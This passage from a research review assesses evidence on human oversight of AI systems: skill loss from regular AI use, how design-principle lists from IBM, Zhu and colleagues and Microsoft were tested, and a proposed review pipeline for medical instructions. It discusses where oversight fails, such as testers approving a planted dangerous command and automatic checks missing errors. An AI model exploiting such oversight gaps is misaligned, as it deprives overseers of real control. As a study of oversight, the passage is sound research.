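Shen and Tamkin's experiment also suggests this. Everyone in the AI group had the same chat assistant, but how much they learned varied widely with what they asked. Some products now have learning modes that encourage the more useful kind of question. Such a mode could change how people use a tool without changing its layout, but the experiment didn't test one.

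### From regular use to missed errors

The claim is that people who use AI regularly practice less, so their skills decline and they miss more of the AI's mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors' skill after regular AI use, but not whether the doctors became worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin measured skills that reviewers need, but after a single session. Faas and colleagues followed the eight tutors who oversaw a learning assistant for three months, but studied how they experienced the work rather than how many errors they caught.

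Other researchers have studied only the last step, whether people catch an AI's errors. According to Sánchez, people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and wrong advice misled even doctors trained in using AI. These studies don't show that long use made people worse at catching errors, because they may have been just as easy to mislead when they first used AI.

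*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, links incomplete checking of AI-written code to a weaker understanding of that code and a weaker sense of owning it. This could become a vicious circle, since developers who understand the code less will find the next change harder to check. But developers may also check less because they already don't understand the code. The study also found that shared team conventions can help people understand code they didn't write. For example, if every program in a company handles payments the same way, a reviewer can notice a deviation without having written any of the programs.

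Even a real loss of skill wouldn't necessarily make results worse overall. In one randomized trial that Sánchez describes, detection AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 percentage points. Suppose that regular use also lowers unaided detection by 6 points, as in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. If doctors use the AI for a share *a* of their patients, the average detection rate changes by

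14.4*a* − 6(1 − *a*)

percentage points. This is positive once they use it for more than about 29% of patients. The calculation combines two studies with different patients, so it is only illustrative, and if AI adds as little as it did for the experienced Norwegian doctors, there is no gain to make up for the loss.

The average also doesn't show who bears the loss. A patient would be worse off if their doctor worked without AI that day, or if the AI failed to mark a growth and the doctor had stopped looking elsewhere. Oversight exists for cases like these. Faas and colleagues point out that an overseer needs at least some judgment that doesn't come from the system. A reviewer who learns what the code does only from the AI's explanation can't use that knowledge to check the explanation, even if she is alert.

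## How well have the design principles been tested?

Experiments on friction or explanations test one feature at a time, but product teams usually work from a whole list of principles. Researchers who propose these lists have mostly checked whether designers understand the principles and recognize them in real products. They have rarely tested whether products that follow the principles give users more control over the result or help them catch more mistakes.

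### Four rounds at IBM

Weisz and colleagues, who all worked at IBM, developed their principles in four rounds. They first drew 7 principles and 22 strategies from a literature review and a look at popular products. They then presented this list to about 50 people at a research workshop and put it in a guide for IBM's designers, which more than 1,000 people read. Informal comments from both groups helped them revise the list to 8 principles and 29 strategies.

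The third round was the main test, an adapted *heuristic evaluation*. In this method, a few evaluators usually check a product against a list of principles to find the product's faults, without testing it on users. This round instead used products to find faults in the list. The evaluators were 18 IBM practitioners from outside the research team, nearly all of them designers. Each spent about an hour on one of nine products from 2023, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and GitHub Copilot, with two evaluators per product. They first looked for examples of each principle with the strategies hidden, so that the strategies wouldn't influence what they found. Then they uncovered the strategies, matched them to their examples and rated the principles.

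The evaluators found 286 examples, at least one for every strategy. Their clarity ratings averaged 4.29 out of 5. They generally considered the principles relevant, but four people who had inspected image or music tools disagreed about the principle on trust and reliance, because they thought overreliance mattered less in creative work. The evaluators also found eight overlaps between parts of the list, and one evaluator refused to copy the same examples again when asked to re-sort them.

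Their examples led to three new strategies, including co-editing and help in specifying outcomes. These two are among the strategies that give users the most control. They came from looking at products rather than from the research literature, so nobody had rated them in the inspection.

The 286 examples are weaker evidence than they sound. Weisz and colleagues had looked at the same nine products when they drafted the list, so it isn't surprising that the list fitted those products. An example also shows only that a product has a feature, not that the feature helps anyone. The evaluators could presumably have found many animated typing bubbles too, even though Weisz and colleagues warn designers about them.

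The inspection left out every strategy under "Design Responsibly", along with one about studying how users think the product works. These strategies describe how a team should work, and the evaluators hadn't been on the teams that built the products. That is a sensible reason to leave them out, but as a result the main test didn't cover the principle most concerned with safety.

In the fourth round, Weisz and colleagues had two IBM product teams try out the whole list of principles in 90-minute workshops. One team was improving Prompt Lab, a tool for testing prompts that was also among the nine inspected products. The other was planning a chat tool for people who do user research. The paper reports 12 participants in its text but lists 14. Together they came up with 102 design ideas, and one participant thought that many "could go on a future roadmap". This is good evidence that the principles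 help designers think of things to build, but the workshops ended with the ideas, so they can't show whether users benefited.

After the final wording changes, 14 of the 18 evaluators rated the principles again, and average clarity rose to 4.58, a small but statistically significant increase. The rewording may explain the increase, but so may familiarity, since these evaluators had already spent an hour working with an earlier version. Ratings from new readers would have been more convincing.

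This is still more checking than many such lists get. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) found that of Google, Apple and Microsoft, only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines.

### From 216 search results to 14 principles

Zhu and colleagues relied much more on published studies. In April 2026, they searched the ACM Digital Library, which covers the main conferences on human-computer interaction, for papers published since 2019. The title had to contain "human-agent" or both "agent" and "design". The search returned 216 records, 211 with full text. They removed 43 papers after reading the titles and abstracts and 62 more after reading the full text, which left 106. The rejected papers included 20 without human users, 17 without evidence for their claims, and two that used "agent" in the economic sense of someone who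 acts on another person's behalf.

A search like this finds papers that use the word "agent", which has long had a wide meaning in human-computer interaction and can refer to a chatbot, an animated character, a robot or a computer opponent in a game. Negotiation was the largest specific field, with 14 papers. One of the three papers behind the principle on acknowledging mistakes compares apologies by AI with apologies by "human agents" (employees) at airlines.

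The search also misses relevant studies whose titles use other words, such as "copilot", "assistant" or "overreliance". It would have missed Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on friction and the experiment in which 248 people checked an agent's plans, although both deal directly with oversight. This may partly explain why the list has principles on human likeness, social cues and apologies, but none on approval fatigue.

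The amount of support also varies. Zhu and colleagues list seven key papers for making an agent's intent visible, five for shared control, four for preventing dependency and one for shared repair. The number of papers doesn't measure the strength of the evidence, but a reader who sees only the 14 principles can't tell which have only one experiment behind them.

### Nine agents, scored by the principles' authors

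Three of the four authors then used the principles to score nine agents. They spent about an hour and a half on each agent, first acting as new users and then as returning ones. For every principle that applied, they gave a rating from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). The paper reports these averages for seven of the agents:

| Agent | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | General assistant | +1.14 |
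| Claude Chat | General assistant | +0.64 |
| Claude Code | Programming | +0.43 |
| Ash | Emotional support | −0.20 |
| Pine AI | Bills and subscriptions | −0.25 |
| Consensus | Search engine for research papers | −0.31 |
| Character.ai | Chats with invented characters | −0.36 |

The lowest score for any principle was −1.22, for preventing unhealthy dependency. According to the published chart's caption, each rating came from one evaluator, so this score is the average of nine individual judgments that add up to −11. The two decimals overstate its precision, but the agents' low score doesn't depend on one or two harsh ratings. If the evaluators had been a full point too strict with five of the nine agents, the corrected average would still be −0.67.

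It is less clear what the score measures. An hour and a half is too short for anyone to become dependent on a chatbot, so the evaluators could only look for features that might encourage dependency, such as flattery. This kind of inspection can't show whether those features do make people dependent.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents in emotionally sensitive and high-stakes settings follow the principles least. But only two of the four agents they mean, Ash and Character.ai, have much to do with emotions. Consensus, which finds research papers, scored worse than Ash, which offers emotional support. Nine products are also too few to separate the effect of the setting from that of other differences, such as company size.

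The evaluators had written the principles themselves, and they revised unclear wording after discussing the ratings. This helps improve the principles but is a weak test of whether other people would give the same scores. A good score is also weak evidence that users oversee an agent well. Claude Code had one of the three best scores, yet when Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into testers' sessions, only 14% of the testers rejected it.

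### Do findings about older agents still hold?

Of the 52 key references that Zhu and colleagues list, 27 were published before 2023, when most agents in this research followed scripts or fixed rules. Zhu and colleagues argue in response that their principles describe a relationship rather than a technology, and that more capable agents make the principles more urgent. This argument holds for the ability to override an agent, but less well for how people react to particular errors.

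The age of the evidence therefore matters much more for some principles than for others. It hardly matters for shared control, where four of the five papers are from 2024 or 2025. It matters more for behavioral consistency, where all four papers are from 2020 or 2021, and for fitting the recovery to the type of failure, where both papers are from 2020. One of those two papers found that incoherent replies could make people like an agent more, because people found the replies funny. That effect is unlikely to hold for more consequential errors, such as the press officer's agent sending the recall notice to the wrong 40 journalists.

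Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Do?*, tested whether their guidelines for software developers lasted. In 2025, they asked 860 developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and condensed the answers into 35 guidelines. A year later, 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer rated the guidelines. Of the definite answers, 92% were that a guideline was clear, 91% that it was relevant and 89% that the developer wanted to adopt it.

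Programming tools changed a great deal in that year, so the result somewhat supports the idea that general advice can outlast the tools it was written for. However, only about 8% of the developers invited at Microsoft responded, and those who did may have had stronger views on AI. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that people may have endorsed guidelines they wouldn't follow in their daily work.

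### Clear and relevant, but does it work?

All three projects examined whether principles are clear or relevant, or whether products follow them. A principle is clear if designers understand it the same way, and relevant if it applies to their product. A clear and relevant principle can still fail to help users, or even harm them.

Suppose a team of designers agrees that the press-release tool should mark uncertain sentences, and they all understand the advice and see that it obviously applies. To find out whether it works, they would have to give some press officers a version with marks and others a version without, then count how many false statements each group catches and how many true ones it needlessly deletes. To measure agency, they would also have to compare the finished releases with what the press officers wanted to say. Asking the press officers whether they felt in control would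 measure only part of their agency.

### Which product would you rather use?

*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) is the largest attempt to measure how design guidelines affect users. It covers Microsoft's 18 guidelines from 2019. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, including Saleema Amershi, who had led the work on the guidelines.

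A *factorial survey* is an experiment in which people read short descriptions that differ in one or two planned ways. Li and colleagues ran one for each guideline. Each participant read about two fictional office programs, one that followed the guideline and one that violated it. For example, one presentation program let users adjust a slide layout that the AI had suggested, and the other didn't. Half the participants read that the program worked well "most of the time", and the other half that it "sometimes" did. All participants rated both programs and then chose one.

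Two of the 18 surveys failed, and the other 16 had 1,043 usable participants. Overall, 87% preferred the program that followed the guideline. The table shows some of the results. The effect size is generalized eta squared, which estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from the difference in design. Li and colleagues call 0.02 small, 0.13 medium and 0.26 large.

| What the better design added | Preferred it | Effect on feeling in control |
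|---|---|---|
| Users can change the AI's suggestion | 93% | 0.32 |
| A button to dismiss suggestions | 92% | 0.23 |
| Notifications wait while the user is busy | 81% | 0.16 |
| A setting for which contacts are important | 89% | 0.10 |
| A notice when the AI feature changes | 90% | 0.03 |

These results support giving users control, at least in terms of how users feel. People wanted to be able to correct and dismiss what the AI did, and expected to feel more in control if they could. But the notification results show that feeling in control isn't enough, because many participants felt more in control with a program that decided when to hold messages back than with one that showed them everything. Others preferred to see every message, also because they wanted control.

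The results on explanations are more worrying, because a guideline can be very popular with users and still make their oversight worse. In Li and colleagues' study, all but one of 65 participants preferred a spreadsheet program described as offering to explain its recommendations, and they trusted it more, even though the description didn't include the explanation itself. Li and colleagues are concerned that people might trust a system merely because it has an explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with a fictional chatbot, explanations did make people accept more wrong answers.

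Similarly, one participant preferred the email program without a setting for important contacts because it promised less. The participant expected it to fail and so "would be watching it more closely". This is quite good oversight, although most product teams would consider it a poor user experience.

One of the two surveys that failed tested the guideline that a system should make clear how well it works, which is probably the one most relevant to appropriate reliance. One program introduced its slide designs with "designs you might like" and the other with "designs you will like". Of the 60 people who had read carefully, 22 saw no difference, and another 20 noticed the wording but didn't take it as a hint about quality. Li and colleagues excluded the survey for this reason, but it still suggests that a cautious word or two won't warn users that an AI can be wrong.

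Participants also read about the programs rather than using them. They compared two programs that were identical except for one helpful feature, and the description didn't mention the time it would take to learn the feature or the clutter it would add to the screen. Whether the AI was described as working well "most of the time" or only "sometimes" made little difference to most results. Li and colleagues suspect that reading one sentence about a faulty program doesn't frustrate people the way using it would. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the AI makes mistakes, which is when oversight matters. Li and colleagues believed earlier research had already established that the guidelines work, and wanted to know how each one affects people's impressions.

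### A test with people who used the AI

In a newer experiment, people worked with a language model instead of reading about one. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, randomly assigned 486 people to develop ideas in different ways. In two human-led versions, the model offered suggestions or asked questions, and the person elaborated on the idea. In the model-led version, the model rewrote the idea on its own.

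The model-led version improved the ideas substantially, but it also made them more alike and left people feeling less ownership of them. The human-led versions improved the ideas too, without these side effects. This supports one part of the co-creation principle, that users should influence what the model produces. A company that measured only the quality of each idea would have missed the model-led version's side effects.

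Maier and colleagues tested only one design choice, and because the task involved ideas, the study couldn't measure whether people catch planted errors. But its random assignment and range of outcomes make it a much better test of a principle than another round of clarity ratings. Randomized studies have also tested friction, one of the strategies of Weisz and colleagues, with less encouraging results.

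### Why there are so many lists

Writing a new principle takes much less work than testing an old one, so a field can accumulate hundreds of principles. In *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 35 papers published before November 2023 that proposed principles for explaining AI systems to their users. These papers contained 246 principles, or 330 after the researchers split those that made more than one point, such as that an explanation should be both timely and adapted to its reader.

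Hughes and colleagues sorted the 330 principles into 43 types, an average of almost eight per type, which suggests a lot of repetition. Papers also proposed much the same principle without citing each other. For example, two recommended that users be able to trace how an explanation came about, and the later one didn't mention the earlier.

The counts depend on judgment. A second person who sorted the principles independently agreed with the first fairly well but far from perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One paper contributed 42 principles. Repetition could be a good sign if separate teams had reached the same conclusion from separate evidence. Of the 35 papers, 19 drew their principles from studies with users, so some of the repetition may have arisen this way. But a study in which users say what they want from an explanation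 doesn't show that getting it improves their decisions.

Only seven of the 330 principles call for users to be able to control the system, and another seven call for designers to test it with users. Some principles also conflict. One paper in the collection advises designers both to make explanations complete and to avoid overwhelming the user. Both are reasonable, but a designer with a small screen has to choose between them. A longer list of principles won't help her choose, but an experiment comparing a short explanation with a complete one might.

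### An oversight system without a user study

The same gap exists for larger designs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes most research on overseeing AI as either conceptual or limited to artificial checking tasks. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, February 2026) is a good example of the conceptual kind, although the researchers did build their system. The paper proposes making human review a fixed part of any system that generates text or screens for important decisions.

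Their example is a tool that writes medication instructions for patients after a medical appointment, including patients with cognitive disabilities or poor eyesight. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes the instructions, following rules for the type of patient.
2. Automatic checks measure how readable the text is and whether it still matches its source.
3. If a score is too low, a warning is missing, or the text contradicts the recorded dose, the tool must send it to a human reviewer before the patient sees it.
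4. Supervisors watch how often this happens and use the reviewers' comments to adjust the rules.

The design saves the reviewer's attention for risky cases, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. It also compares the text with the recorded dose, which is much better than relying on the AI's own account of its work.

But Jerry and colleagues report no user study, and they acknowledge that they have yet to find out how well the automatic checks match human judgment. The whole design depends on this, because it stops only the errors that the checks flag and the reviewer then notices. If the checks flagged 80% of dangerous instructions and reviewers noticed the danger in 60% of those, the system would stop 48%, and about half would reach patients. These percentages are invented, and the paper reports no real ones. Supervisors couldn't easily tell how many errors the system was stopping either,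 since a fall in the number of flagged texts could mean that the model has improved or that the checks have stopped working.

### The evidence, claim by claim

| Claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The six principles for generative tools are clear and relevant | Ratings by 18 IBM practitioners and workshops with two IBM teams (Weisz and colleagues) | A comparison of users who have the recommended features with users who don't |
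| The 14 principles for agents suit today's agents | 106 papers, many on older agents, and scores by the authors (Zhu and colleagues) | Scores from outsiders, and older experiments repeated with current agents |
| Following Microsoft's guidelines makes people feel more in control | Surveys of 1,043 people who read about fictional programs (Li and colleagues) | Use of real products, and a measure of actual control |
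| People who lead the work keep a sense of ownership | A randomized experiment with 486 people (Maier and colleagues) | Longer use, and tasks with errors to catch |
| People can find an agent's mistakes by reviewing its work | Mostly discouraging experiments, some with only 12 people or an old model | Larger tests with current agents on people's own work |
| Friction makes people check more carefully | Randomized experiments of an hour or less, with mixed results | Tests over weeks of normal use |
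| Repeated approval requests wear people down | One company's test with 1,053 paid testers | Random assignment to many or few requests |
| Regular AI use weakens the skills that oversight needs | A short experiment on learning, and conflicting studies of doctors | Tests of how well regular users catch AI errors after months of use |
| Sending risky output to a human reviewer makes oversight effective | A system built without a user study (Jerry and colleagues) | The share of errors that the checks and the reviewers miss |
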